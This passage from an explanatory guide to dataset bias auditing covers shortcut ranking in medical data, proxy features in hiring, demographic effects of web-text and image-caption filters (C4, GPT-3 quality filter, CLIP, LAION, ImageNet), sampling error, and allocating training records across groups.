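The year and the image's original size ranked above every characteristic of the patient. Size has no medical meaning, but it can indicate which camera or clinic produced the image. Although the researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions, a model could still recover the original size.

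A utility of 0.05 is hard to interpret, so Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much damage a shortcut of that strength could do. They added to the data an artificial mark that any model could detect, and varied how closely it matched the label. They trained a diagnostic model on each version, then tested it once with the mark still matching the label and once with the relationship reversed. When the mark had the same utility as the real attributes, the reversal lowered the AUC by about 0.2, enough to take a model from 0.90 to 0.70. This is an approximate worst case, because real attributes are harder to detect than the mark and their links with disease seldom reverse completely.

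The second dataset contained 5,201 extracts from medical notes, labelled for language that stigmatises patients. A doctor who writes that a patient "claims" to brush their teeth may be expressing doubt, whereas "insurance claims" is neutral. Clinical specialty had higher utility than race or sex in two of the three tasks, the ones on patients' compliance and on their appearance or demeanour. Specialty can still act as a proxy for race or sex, since the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were all female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A model that relies on specialty could therefore treat patients differently by race or sex without identifying either.

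The third dataset contained 34,386 intensive-care records used to predict death. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading. A missing reading can reflect a hospital's routines as well as a patient's condition, so its link with death may not hold at other hospitals. In the worst case, AUC again fell by as much as 0.2.

### What the ranking can miss

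G-AUDIT can only score attributes that someone recorded. The skin audit included no attribute for rulers, so it could not have ranked them. It also left out images with any missing attribute, so it covered fewer than 25,331 images. If one group's records are more often incomplete, the audit will reveal less about that group. G-AUDIT also scores attributes one at a time, so it can miss those that predict the label only in combination.

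Skin colour's utility of 0.000 means that it gave almost no information about whether a lesion in this dataset was malignant. Utility doesn't measure how accurate a model would be. Suppose 200 of 10,000 images show dark skin, and 20% of lesions are malignant on both dark and light skin. Utility would be zero, but a model trained on these images might find 90% of cancers on light skin and 50% on dark skin.

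The scores also have no fixed threshold for danger, and Drenkow and colleagues advise against comparing them across datasets. They describe the results as hypotheses for experts to check. For example, a ventilator is highly detectable in the intensive-care data, but it may be a legitimate sign of severe illness.

Other tools cover some of these gaps. *Assessing the Risk of Discriminatory Bias in Classification Datasets* (Dai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk from general properties of a dataset, so nobody has to name the groups that might be harmed. *ShortKit-ML* combines several detectors that examine embeddings. In its tests on artificial data, three of 12 detectors reported a shortcut where there was none. Requiring at least seven to agree eliminated these false alarms, but it also missed the weakest shortcut, which only five detectors found.

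### When a feature linked to a group should stay

An auditor who finds a proxy still has to decide whether to remove it. Suppose the employer is hiring for a warehouse, and 60% of group A but only 30% of group B hold a forklift licence. In both groups, 70% of licence holders do good work, compared with 30% of everyone else. Interviewing only licence holders gives an impact ratio of 0.5, but unlike the home district, the licence predicts good work within each group. Without it, the employer would pass over some capable members of B in favour of less capable ones.

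The argument for removing the licence is that members of B may have had less chance to train for it, so using it would carry that disadvantage into hiring. The employer could avoid this by training people after hiring them. The case for requiring a licence is weak if training is cheap, but strong if an untrained driver would endanger others from the first day.

Comparing people within each group is therefore a useful check, but it can mislead when the label is biased. If managers underrate everyone who has taken a career break, breaks will seem relevant in both groups even if they don't affect anyone's work. As the research on arrests and policing showed, a feature can also improve predictions of a biased label while making predictions of the true outcome worse.

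In medicine, the protected attribute itself may be relevant. Yang and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, where a model should rely on sex to the extent that it affects risk. Glocker and colleagues cite research showing that a fair model sometimes needs information about group membership. Using race is harder to justify, because race may affect disease only indirectly, for instance through poverty, and that link varies between places and over time. A model that uses race instead of poverty will misjudge wealthy Black patients and poor White ones. Yang and colleagues leave the choice to the organisation that deploys the model. It knows its patients, but it may also prefer whatever data is cheapest to collect. An auditor can ask the organisation to measure the suspected cause directly or, if it can't, to justify keeping the proxy with evidence from its own patients.

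## Auditing text and images collected from the web

The audits described so far begin with a table of patients, applicants or images, each with a label and some recorded features. Language models and image generators learn from billions of pages and pictures that programs have copied from the web, and nobody has recorded who wrote them or who appears in them. The data are not a sample from any list of people, so the auditor has no obvious reference population. The auditor also cannot read everything. C4, a collection of English web text that Google built in 2019, holds 365 million documents, which would take one person more than 11 years to read at one second each.

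The auditor can still follow the data through the developer's processing and compare what enters each step with what leaves it.

| Step | What the software does | Who can lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Copies pages, often through the public archive Common Crawl | People in countries with few websites |
| Language identification | Keeps pages that score as English, or as another chosen language | Writers who mix languages |
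| Quality filter | Keeps pages that resemble chosen reference texts or pass rules on length and repetition | Writers whose topics or styles are rare in the reference texts |
| Blocklist | Drops pages that contain a listed word or come from a listed site | Speakers of some dialects, LGBTQ+ people |
| Deduplication | Drops copies | Depends on whose work other sites copy |
| Image-text matching | Keeps pictures whose captions appear to fit | People outside English-speaking countries, older women |

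Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, located the servers hosting 175,000 randomly chosen pages in C4. Just over half were in the United States. For every 1,000 American pages there were 34 from India, one from the Philippines and fewer than one each from Pakistan and Nigeria, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. Many foreign sites rent space in American data centres, so the true gap is probably smaller.

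### The C4 blocklist

C4's developers dropped every document that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, such as "sex". The list was originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting those words. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the collection without this filter and compared the two versions. The filter had removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, presumably because longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word.

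To see whose writing the blocklist had removed, the researchers used a model trained on 60 million tweets to estimate each document's dialect. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. Most of the removed text was not pornography. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% fell into largely sexual clusters, and other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics. The researchers also read a small sample of removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

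However, the blocklist does not explain most of the shortage of African American English. Documents in the dialect make up 0.07% of the finished C4, and restoring the 42% that the blocklist removed would raise their share only to about 0.11%. Either very few of these documents reached the blocklist step, or the model used to identify the dialect, which was trained on tweets, seldom detects it in more formal writing.

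Lists of websites can be just as imprecise. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a list of about 3.7 million adult web addresses, from a collection that schools usually use to control internet access. The list includes several social networks because some of their users post adult material, so a developer who deletes everything on the list also deletes the other users' posts.

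### What quality filters reward

OpenAI trained its 2020 language model GPT-3 partly on web pages chosen by a quality filter, which scored each page by how much it resembled books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Each school's location gave them some information about the writers' backgrounds, which web text normally lacks.

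Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. With other factors held constant, each of the following went with a rise of about one percentage point in a school's average score:

- a 14-point rise in the urban share of the county's population
- a 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees
- a doubling of local home values
- a quadrupling of the number of pupils.

These effects are individually small but larger in combination. By the same estimates, a school would score about 9 points higher than another if its county were fully urban rather than half rural and it had four times the pupils, four times the local home values and a local share of graduates 34 points higher. All the measured traits together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

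The filter might score articles from better-funded schools higher because they are better, so Gururangan and colleagues compared its scores with other measures of quality. Articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. In English-language exams, the essay question affected the filter's score far more than the examiner's grade did, and answers to one question about advertising scored 67 points above the baseline. Pulitzer-winning poems and plays scored lower than fan fiction. The researchers accept that developers must select text somehow, since much of the web is spam and boilerplate, but they want developers to state and justify their criteria.

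### Writers who describe themselves

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied web authors without guessing their race or sex. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted the topics, occupations and places mentioned there, and ran ten filters on another page from each site.

They set each model-based filter to drop roughly the lowest-scoring tenth of pages. At that setting, a GPT-3-style filter dropped 33% of pages by home inspectors and 24% of those by estate agents, while pages by journalists and historians scored well. The simple rules DeepMind used for its Gopher model removed 42% of pages by jewellery designers and 16% of those by counsellors. Shops and designers often publish pictures, product names and short descriptions, which such rules treat as poor text.

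One widely used language identification tool removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe, even though every page had already passed a looser test for English. Some pages contained names that the tool did not recognise as English, and others repeated their content in a second language. Pages from Asia still scored lowest after the researchers controlled for topic and length.

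Not every expected bias appeared. Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's wealth and its scores, and they found that most filters removed organisations' pages more often than individuals'. They also point out that some people may welcome removal because they don't want companies to train models on their work.

Deduplication has had less scrutiny of this kind, and it could raise or lower a group's share of the data. If 500 sites reprint a news story about group A and only one carries a newsletter by group B, removing copies raises B's share. But if B's newsletters all follow one template, a program that deletes near-copies may keep only one of them.

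### Matching captions to pictures

Builders of image collections often filter with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures. CLIP converts a picture and a caption into embeddings, x and y, and the filter calculates their cosine similarity:

similarity = (x · y) / (|x| |y|).

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images, excludes image-caption pairs that scored below 0.3.

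*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) applied the filter to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, a similar collection, and kept the top 30%. English captions passed 48% of the time, more often than captions in any other language. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than those with other identity words. A commercial face-analysis tool found a single face in about 11,000 pictures. It labelled 42% more of these faces male than female before filtering, and 64% more among those that passed. Hong and colleagues call this *exclusion amplification*, because the filter removes a larger share of a group that is already smaller.

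The effect of sex depended on age. Pictures of older women passed less often than pictures of older men, while pictures of boys passed less often than pictures of girls. Pictures grouped as Black passed most often and those grouped as Asian least often, so the filter did not consistently exclude minorities. The racial grouping relied on CLIP's own embeddings, which makes it weaker evidence than self-reported race would be.

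The filter also changed how the remaining captions described people. A caption containing "technology" or "career" was more likely to pass if it also had a word for a man, and a caption containing "queen" was more likely to pass if it also had a word for a woman. The finished collection is skewed whatever the cause, but these results don't prove that CLIP responds to the people themselves, because some groups may appear more often on websites with careful captions.

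### ImageNet's person categories

ImageNet's creators took their categories from WordNet, a database of English nouns, rather than using captions. They searched the web for pictures of each category and paid people to confirm the matches. A team that included some of the creators later reviewed the 2,832 categories of people. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes the team's two rounds of checks.

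| Round | Categories kept | Images kept |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Twelve graduate students flagged offensive or sensitive labels | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| Paid raters judged how easily each label calls up a picture | 158 | 133,697 |

The first round removed slurs, along with labels such as "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist" that could offend if a program applied them to a stranger. The second dealt with labels that nobody can confirm from a photo, such as "philanthropist" and "Bahamian". A search engine will still return pictures for "Bahamian", probably of people in traditional costume, and a model trained on these pictures learns to identify Bahamians by the costume.

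The second check, in which raters scored how easy each category was to picture, was imperfect. Raters gave "daughter" the top score, perhaps because they pictured their own, although a photo can't show that a woman is a daughter. The researchers proposed removing the unsafe categories and advised against training models on categories that are hard to picture. The version of ImageNet released in 2021 leaves out most categories of people.

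### LAION and the effect of scale

Developers used LAION's collections to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Many researchers hoped that larger collections would dilute harmful content. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, tested this by comparing a model trained on LAION-400M with one trained on LAION-2B-en, which has about 2 billion image-text pairs. For each portrait photo, each model divided a total score of 1 among a fixed list of labels.

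| | 400 million pairs | 2 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "human being" | 0.186 | 0.094 |
| Score for "criminal", Black women | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Score for "criminal", Black men | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Black women for whom "criminal" scored highest | 21.2% | 41.3% |

The models had to choose from the list, so these figures don't show how often either would label someone a criminal unprompted. In 2024 Birhane and colleagues extended the test to 14 models. According to the summary of their results in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), training on the larger collection raised the probability of the "criminal" label by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men in some large models, but lowered it in some smaller ones.

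Looser filtering may also have contributed, because the minimum similarity for accepting a pair was 0.28 for LAION-2B-en and 0.3 for LAION-400M. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of size by drawing random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs from a collection of 100 billion. When tested on whether "male" or "female" better fitted random ImageNet pictures, models chose "male" about 85% of the time at every data size. Links between sex and occupation did not weaken with more data either. Scale alone did not remove these associations, but the test gives no general reason to expect that scale will make them worse.

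The most serious finding about LAION came in 2023, when the researcher David Thiel identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. LAION withdrew the collection that December and released a cleaned version in 2024. Audits of the older collections have since become more thorough. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* annotated the people in the whole collection instead of a sample, and *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) covers age, gender, race and emotion.

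### How English-centred data affects other regions

Filter audits show whom a filter removes from the data, but researchers have to train models with and without the filter to learn whether the removal affects the models. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained one set of models on image-caption pairs with English captions and another on pairs from around the world with the captions translated into English. Training used 10 billion pairs in both cases.

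| Test | English only | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Household objects in 63 countries | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages | 68.3% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| Finding the caption for a picture (COCO) | 59.3% | 54.0% |

The English-only model misidentified Tehran's Milad Tower as the CN Tower in Toronto. It correctly identified household objects in 29.9% of pictures from homes with a monthly income under $200 and 62.4% of those from the richest homes, a gap of 32.5 points. Training on worldwide data reduced the gap only to 27.4 points.

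The last two rows help explain why English filtering became standard. ImageNet and COCO consist mostly of Western pictures, and developers choose filters that raise scores on such tests. Developers can partly avoid this choice. Pouget and colleagues matched the English-only results by training on worldwide data first and then briefly on English-only data.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of CLIP filtering by comparing 5 billion English pairs chosen by CLIP with 5 billion chosen at random from the English part of their data. Models trained on the CLIP-chosen pairs scored better on Western tests but worse on tests of cultural diversity.

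Increasing the dataset's size helped more here than it did with gender stereotypes. With the same amount of computing, one model's accuracy at guessing where household pictures came from rose from 35.9% to 41.7% when the number of different image-text pairs increased from 10 billion to 100 billion. The paper also reports smaller gaps in accuracy between regions and income groups, but the changes were slight. Five of six comparisons improved, none by more than 1.2 points, and one got worse.

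### Sampling, counting and comparing

An auditor with access to the data should save a random sample before and after every filter. If a share p of n sampled items has some property, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Hong and colleagues found sexually explicit text in 211 of roughly 400,000 sampled items, which scales up to about 6.8 million of the full 12.8 billion. The 95% confidence interval is 5.8 to 7.7 million, so their published range of 6.3 to 7.2 million is too narrow. Even the wider range understates the uncertainty, because they sampled websites and then took the items on them, and items from the same site tend to be alike.

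Sampling is also a poor way to rule out rare content. If none of n sampled items has a property, its true share of the collection could still be as high as about 3/n. A collection of 5 billion items could therefore contain as many as about 1.5 million bad ones even if a sample of 10,000 contains none. Thiel found abuse images partly by checking files against digital fingerprints of known ones.

Keyword searches are a quick way to count mentions of groups, but someone has to read examples to check what the words refer to. Hong and colleagues dropped "black" and "white" from their analysis because the captions mostly described clothes. When a group is rare, a classifier can flag more documents from outside the group than from within it. Suppose 0.1% of documents are in a certain dialect, and a classifier recognises 80% of them but also flags 1% of everything else. Only 7% of the flagged documents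 will be in the dialect. If a blocklist keeps 58% of the dialect's documents and 94% of others, about 91% of the flagged documents will pass, and a gap of 36 percentage points will look like 3. Checking a few hundred flagged documents by hand would reveal how many were misclassified.

To compare a filter's input with its output, the auditor calculates each group's pass rate:

share after = share before × (group's pass rate ÷ overall pass rate).

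If a filter passes 30% of all the data but only 24% of the items from a group that makes up 10% of the data, that group's share falls to 8%. Three such filters in a row would reduce it to 5.1%, so the auditor should test filters one at a time and also together, in the order the developer runs them. Pass rates also need margins of error. In one of Hong and colleagues' comparisons, 608 of 2,444 pictures grouped as female passed, as did 847 of 3,070 grouped as male. The difference was 2.7 percentage points, with a margin of error running from 0.4 to 5.0 points.

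The final check is to train small models on the data with and without the suspect filter, using equal numbers of examples, and test them on the groups that lost the most data to it. Repeating each run with different random starting points, as Pouget and colleagues did three times, shows whether a difference is larger than chance would produce.

### Pictures collected with consent

*Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024) points out that most labels for sex or race in image collections are annotators' impressions. In Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), released in November 2025, the people pictured described themselves instead. FHIBE has 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, all of whom agreed to take part, were paid and can withdraw their pictures.

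Recruiting, paying and checking people makes each FHIBE picture far more expensive than one copied from the web, and LAION-400M is almost 40,000 times larger than FHIBE. FHIBE is therefore a test set, which can show that a model works worse for some people but can't replace the model's training data. It averages about 24 people per country, too few for reliable separate results for men and women in most countries. People who volunteer for a paid photo project may also differ from the people a system will be used on.

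### Closed training sets

Most of these studies depended on public data. OpenAI never released the pictures that trained CLIP, so nobody outside the company can check whether the filter favours material like its own training set. Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind could not release their 100 billion pairs either. An outside auditor of a closed model can only give it inputs and measure its outputs.

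That is enough to find a gap but seldom enough to explain it. Open data let Dodge and colleagues look for a cause. They asked a model questions such as which of two people, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver, and found that it tended to link Arabs with negative answers and Jews with positive ones. They then searched C4, on which an earlier version of the model had been trained. In paragraphs mentioning "Arab", 65.7% of the emotionally charged words were positive, compared with 73.2% in those mentioning "Jewish". The gap was smaller in *New York Times* articles and absent in those from Al Jazeera. This does not prove that the text caused the model's bias, but researchers could test that by changing the mix of sources and training again. An auditor of a closed model can't run that test or tell whether a fault came from the crawl, a filter or later training.

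The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A list of sources can show that the data relies heavily on American websites, but not whose content the filters removed. Customers can start by asking the developer what share of content each filter kept, by language and country. These are aggregate figures, so the developer can disclose them without releasing the data.

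## Deciding how much data to collect from each group

When a group has few records in the data, or a model makes more mistakes on its members, an organisation should find out whether more records would help before deciding how many to collect. Collecting them costs money, intrudes on the people sampled and sometimes does nothing for the group.

### Dividing a fixed number of records

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model a group's error as the sum of three parts:

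error of group g ≈ σ_g² / n_g^p + τ_g² / n^q + δ_g,

where n_g is the number of training records from the group and n is the total from all groups. The part with n_g shrinks only as the group's own records accumulate, while the part with n shrinks whoever the new records come from. The floor, δ_g, remains however much data the developer collects. A large σ_g² means that the group is hard to learn, and a large p means that extra records reduce the error quickly.

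In the hiring example, if experience improves performance equally in groups A and B, records from either group help the model learn that effect. But if the groups' average ratings differ for some other reason, the model can learn B's average only from B's records.

Suppose the developer can afford a fixed number of records and wants the lowest average error across the population. If γ_g is the group's population share, its best share of the training set is

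α_g = (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) / Σ (γ_h σ_h²)^(1/(p+1)),

where the sum runs over all groups h. At this allocation, swapping a record from one group for a record from another can't lower the average error. The floor and the part with n drop out because neither depends on how the developer divides a fixed total.

In one example, a minority makes up 10% of the population and is as easy to learn as the majority. If p is 0.5, the exponent is 2/3. The minority's term is 0.1^(2/3) = 0.215 and the majority's is 0.9^(2/3) = 0.932, so the minority should supply 0.215 / (0.215 + 0.932), or about 19%, of the records. If p is 1, its share rises to 25%. If the minority's σ² is four times the majority's, its share is 37% when p is 0.5 and 40% when p is 1.

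The table applies this to 1,000 records when p is 0.5 and σ² is 1 in both groups, and it leaves out the other two parts of the error.

| Records from the minority | Minority's error | Majority's error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (population share) | 10.0% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| 188 (lowest average) | 7.3% | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| 500 (equal groups) | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

Sampling in proportion to population is therefore not the best choice even for a developer who cares only about the average error. Increasing the minority records from 100 to 188 hardly changes the average error but cuts the minority's error by more than a quarter. A developer who wants to protect the worst-served group would collect equal numbers of records from each group here and accept a slightly higher average error.

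### Five datasets and an unstable pilot

Rolf and colleagues tested the model on five datasets. They varied each group's share of the training data while keeping the total fixed, and ran further tests with different totals to estimate p for each group. The last column below shows the effect of doubling a group's records, calculated from those estimates. It covers only the part of the error that depends on the group's own data.

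| Task | Groups | Fall in error from doubling the group's records |
|---|---|---|
| Does the thing pictured move by air or by land? | Animals / vehicles | 28% / 31% |
| Is a skin lesion malignant? | Aged 55 and over / under 55 | 13% / 9% |
| Will an online student earn a certificate? | At most secondary education / more | 9% / 5% |
| What rating accompanies a book review? | History / fantasy | 5% / 1% |
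| Does a person earn over $50,000? | Women / men | 1% / 14% |

In the picture task, data from the other group made almost no difference. In the tasks on certificates, reviews and income, the total amount of data also mattered. The formula for the best allocation requires the same p in every group, so it is only approximate for most of these tasks. The estimates are also imprecise, because quite different values can fit the same results.

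Average error stayed nearly flat across a wide range of allocations and rose sharply only near the extremes, such as when animals supplied less than 10% or more than 80% of the pictures. Over the same range, the error for each group could change considerably. Developers can therefore help a badly served group with little increase in average error. Giving scarce records more weight in training can partly make up for a poor allocation, but it helped less than a good allocation did.

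A developer has to estimate σ² and p before collecting the main dataset, usually from a small pilot. Rolf and colleagues simulated this with pilots of 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres, which they used to choose the allocation that should minimise the larger of the two genres' errors. On average, this worked better than sampling the genres equally or in proportion to their population shares. But across ten pilots, the recommended share of one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new dataset of 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% for one of 40,000. A pilot can suggest which group needs more data, but it is too unreliable to set quotas for a dataset several times its size.

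### Groups whose share hardly matters

Later experiments found that the allocation made little difference for many groups. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed the disadvantaged group from the training data entirely and measured the gap in false negative rates between groups. The gap changed significantly in only three of eight comparisons across seven datasets. It widened from 8 to 21 percentage points for women in an income dataset and from 1 to 6 points for women in a set of chest X-rays, but narrowed from 36 to 29 points for unmarried people in the income data.

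Faulty labels did more damage. When Ceccon and colleagues changed 20% of women's positive labels in the income data to negative, the gap widened from 8 to 21 points, as much as when they deleted every woman from the data. With labels this faulty, leaving the disadvantaged group out gave a smaller gap than including it in six of the eight comparisons. Only one of those six differences exceeded its standard deviation, so the result is weak evidence for leaving any group out, but it is a good reason to check a group's labels before paying for more of them.

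In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared many more groups. They fine-tuned (further trained) models that had already been trained on a random sample, using datasets of a fixed size in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. The tasks were to detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays, malignant skin lesions and toxic comments. The slope of accuracy against a group's share ranged from 0 to 0.14, a gain of up to 14 percentage points as the share rose from 0% to 100%.

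| Task and grouping | Gain when the whole network is fine-tuned | Gain when only the last layer is fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, by source of the image | 12.9 points | 2.0 |
| Skin lesions, by sex | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Comments, by mention of sexual orientation | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Comments, by mention of race | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| X-rays, by front or side view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| X-rays, by sex | 0.4 | 0.1 |
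| X-rays, White or non-White | −0.3 | −0.2 |

Differences of about a point may be noise, since a random split of the skin images gave a slope of −1.0 points. Even so, the X-ray model did about as well on women when its fine-tuning data contained no women as when it contained only women.

Alloula and colleagues checked whether the groups that gained most were those with few records in the original training data, those for which the original model was inaccurate, or those with unusual base rates. None of these explanations held in all three datasets. But groups with poor initial accuracy did tend to gain more in the X-ray and comment datasets, so it remains a reasonable clue to which groups will benefit.

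### The latent separation hypothesis

Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share of the training data matters when the model represents its members differently from other people with the same label. They call this the *latent separation hypothesis*, after the model's latent representations, or embeddings. If X-rays of men and women with the same diagnosis have similar embeddings, a rule learned from men will also work for women. If those embeddings are far apart, the training data must include examples from both.

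The researchers illustrated this with a small network that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even. The digits were red or green, and the embeddings of the two colours overlapped. Removing all the red digits from the fine-tuning data barely affected accuracy on red digits. The embeddings of digits below five were further from those of the higher digits, and removing the low digits sharply reduced accuracy on them.

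A theorem supports one direction of the hypothesis. Let ε be an upper limit on the total variation distance between two groups' embeddings among cases with the same label. If two models differ only because their fine-tuning data had different group shares, then for each group

|change in the group's accuracy| ≤ 2ε + |change in overall accuracy|.

If ε is 0.05 and overall accuracy changes by 1 point, no group's accuracy can change by more than 11 points. This is because a classifier divides the space of embeddings into a positive and a negative region. The share of a group's sick patients who fall in the positive region is within ε of the share for all sick patients, and the same holds for healthy patients. Each model's accuracy on the group is therefore within ε, or 5 points, of its overall accuracy. Comparing two models doubles that margin to 10 points, and the change in overall accuracy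 adds 1 more.

The theorem applies to yes-or-no predictions, with accuracy averaged equally over positive and negative cases. It assumes that fine-tuning changes only the last layer, leaving the embedding fixed, and that both models are tested on the same population. Because the theorem gives only an upper limit, low separation guarantees that a group's share matters little, but high separation does not prove that it matters a lot.

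The limit is loose in practice. It was mostly below 25 points but exceeded 50 for the skin images, where last-layer fine-tuning changed accuracy by no more than about 2 points. Alloula and colleagues also measured the distance separately on each dimension of the embeddings and took the average. The theorem requires the distance between whole embeddings, which can be larger.

Most of the support therefore comes from experiments. Separation and sensitivity to group shares were also correlated, at 0.33 to 0.93, when the researchers fine-tuned whole networks or trained them from scratch. In two large X-ray models built by other teams, the groups defined by the type of image were the most separated. Balancing the data by view or procedure raised average group accuracy by about 3 points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. When the researchers trained a model to bring the groups'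 embeddings closer together, its sensitivity to group shares disappeared. Its overall accuracy also fell from 79.4% to 73.7%, so that experiment does not isolate the effect of separation.

An auditor can measure separation before anyone collects new data, which makes it an easy screening test. Like any comparison of merged categories, it can miss differences within a broad group such as non-White patients.

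### Buying data from several sources

Developers who decide to collect more data often can't choose people by group. A clinic may learn whether patients are physically active only after it has paid to examine them. In *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources*, Harding, Singh and Kandasamy (2026) consider a researcher who has $1,000 to estimate average body-mass index in a state where 25% of adults are active. An urban clinic charges $1 per measurement, but 80% of its patients are active. A rural clinic charges $2, and 25% of its patients are active, the same share as in the state.

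| Measurements bought | Active people | Inactive people | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 urban | 800 | 200 | 346 |
| 500 rural | 125 | 375 | 500 |
| 152 urban and 424 rural | 228 | 348 | 529 |

The effective sample size is the number of records divided by the design effect, which accounts for weighting. The best mixture improves on matching the population by only 6%. The researcher's aim makes a bigger difference. If the aim is to estimate the averages for active and inactive people with the smallest combined squared error, the same method gives 600 urban and 200 rural measurements.

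These results hold only if active people at the urban clinic resemble active people elsewhere, and likewise for inactive people. This assumption often fails for medical records. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) describe the trade-off for hospitals that pool their data in *The Data Addition Dilemma*. More records reduce random error, but they can cause distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learns from and the cases it will be used on. Another hospital may treat different illnesses or order different tests, and adding its records makes the model fit that hospital's patients more closely. Rolf and colleagues found a similar effect in skin images. Removing one study, which supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images and contained only benign lesions, raised the AUC on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

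### Combining intensive-care records

In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested whether simple rules could identify which hospital's data would be most useful to add. They used intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals, starting with 1,000 patients from the hospital where the model would be used and then adding up to 1,000 from another.

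Neither a group's share of the added data nor its number of patients reliably predicted how much the group's accuracy would improve. A score for how closely the added patients resembled the target hospital's patients didn't predict it either. At one hospital, adding data from any of the other hospitals improved accuracy for Black and White patients but almost always reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". Only about 5% of that hospital's patients were in the Other group, so a test set of 400 would contain about 21 of them, and one more error would lower the group's accuracy by almost 5 percentage points. With so few patients, some of the apparent harm may be chance, and real patterns may have gone undetected.

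A better predictor was *mean discrepancy*, the difference between the share of a group that the model predicts will have a positive outcome and the share who have one. If a model predicts death for 20% of a group and 8% die, at least 12% of its predictions must be wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 88%. Adding data that reduced a minority group's discrepancy tended to raise the model's accuracy for that group. But a low discrepancy doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because opposite errors cancel out. In the hiring example, the model selects 50 people from group A, and 50 have good ratings, yet it is wrong about 20 of them. The measure is also of limited help in choosing a hospital, because the developer must first train a model on the combined data and test it on labelled patients, and could then compare accuracy directly.

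Distribution shift can leave a model's scores too high or too low even when the model ranks patients well. Recalibration corrects this by adjusting the scores to match the outcomes of patients held back from training. Tan and colleagues set aside 200 patients for this and fitted a curve that adjusts the scores without reversing their order. The table gives the average change in accuracy for the most helpful, middle and least helpful hospital to add.

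| Group | Recalibrated? | Best | Median | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | No | +4.2 points | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| Black | Yes | +3.4 | +1.5 | −5.9 |
| Other | No | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 |
| Other | Yes | +8.7 | +0.1 | −13.0 |
| White | No | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| White | Yes | +2.8 | +2.2 | +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that well-chosen data and recalibration work best together. In principle, new data can improve the ranking of patients, and recalibration can then correct the level of the scores. The combination gave the largest gains for White and Other patients. But for Black and Other patients, recalibration made the worst results worse, probably because few of the 200 patients came from these groups and the curve mostly fitted everyone else. Choosing the right hospital mattered more than recalibrating, and a developer who does both should check the recalibrated scores separately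 in each group.

### From a small experiment to a decision

A developer can use existing data to test whether a group's share of the training set affects the model's accuracy for that group. After checking the labels, the developer trains models on datasets of the same size but with different shares of the group, such as none, its present share and twice that share, and repeats each run with different random samples. If the group's accuracy varies no more between shares than between repeats, its share is probably not the problem.

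The next step is to draw a learning curve for each group, which plots its error against its number of records. Suppose groups B and C each have 1,000 records and an error of 30%. More records can't reduce B's error below 10% or C's below 25%, and in both groups the error above that minimum halves whenever the number of records quadruples. With 4,000 records each, B's error would fall to 20% but C's only to 27.5%, a difference that can't be seen from their current error rates.

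*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) explains why the remedies differ. It divides a group's error into variance, noise and statistical bias. Variance comes from having too few records, noise from missing information about people, and statistical bias from a model too simple for the group. The first three rows below follow this analysis, and the last adds distribution shift.

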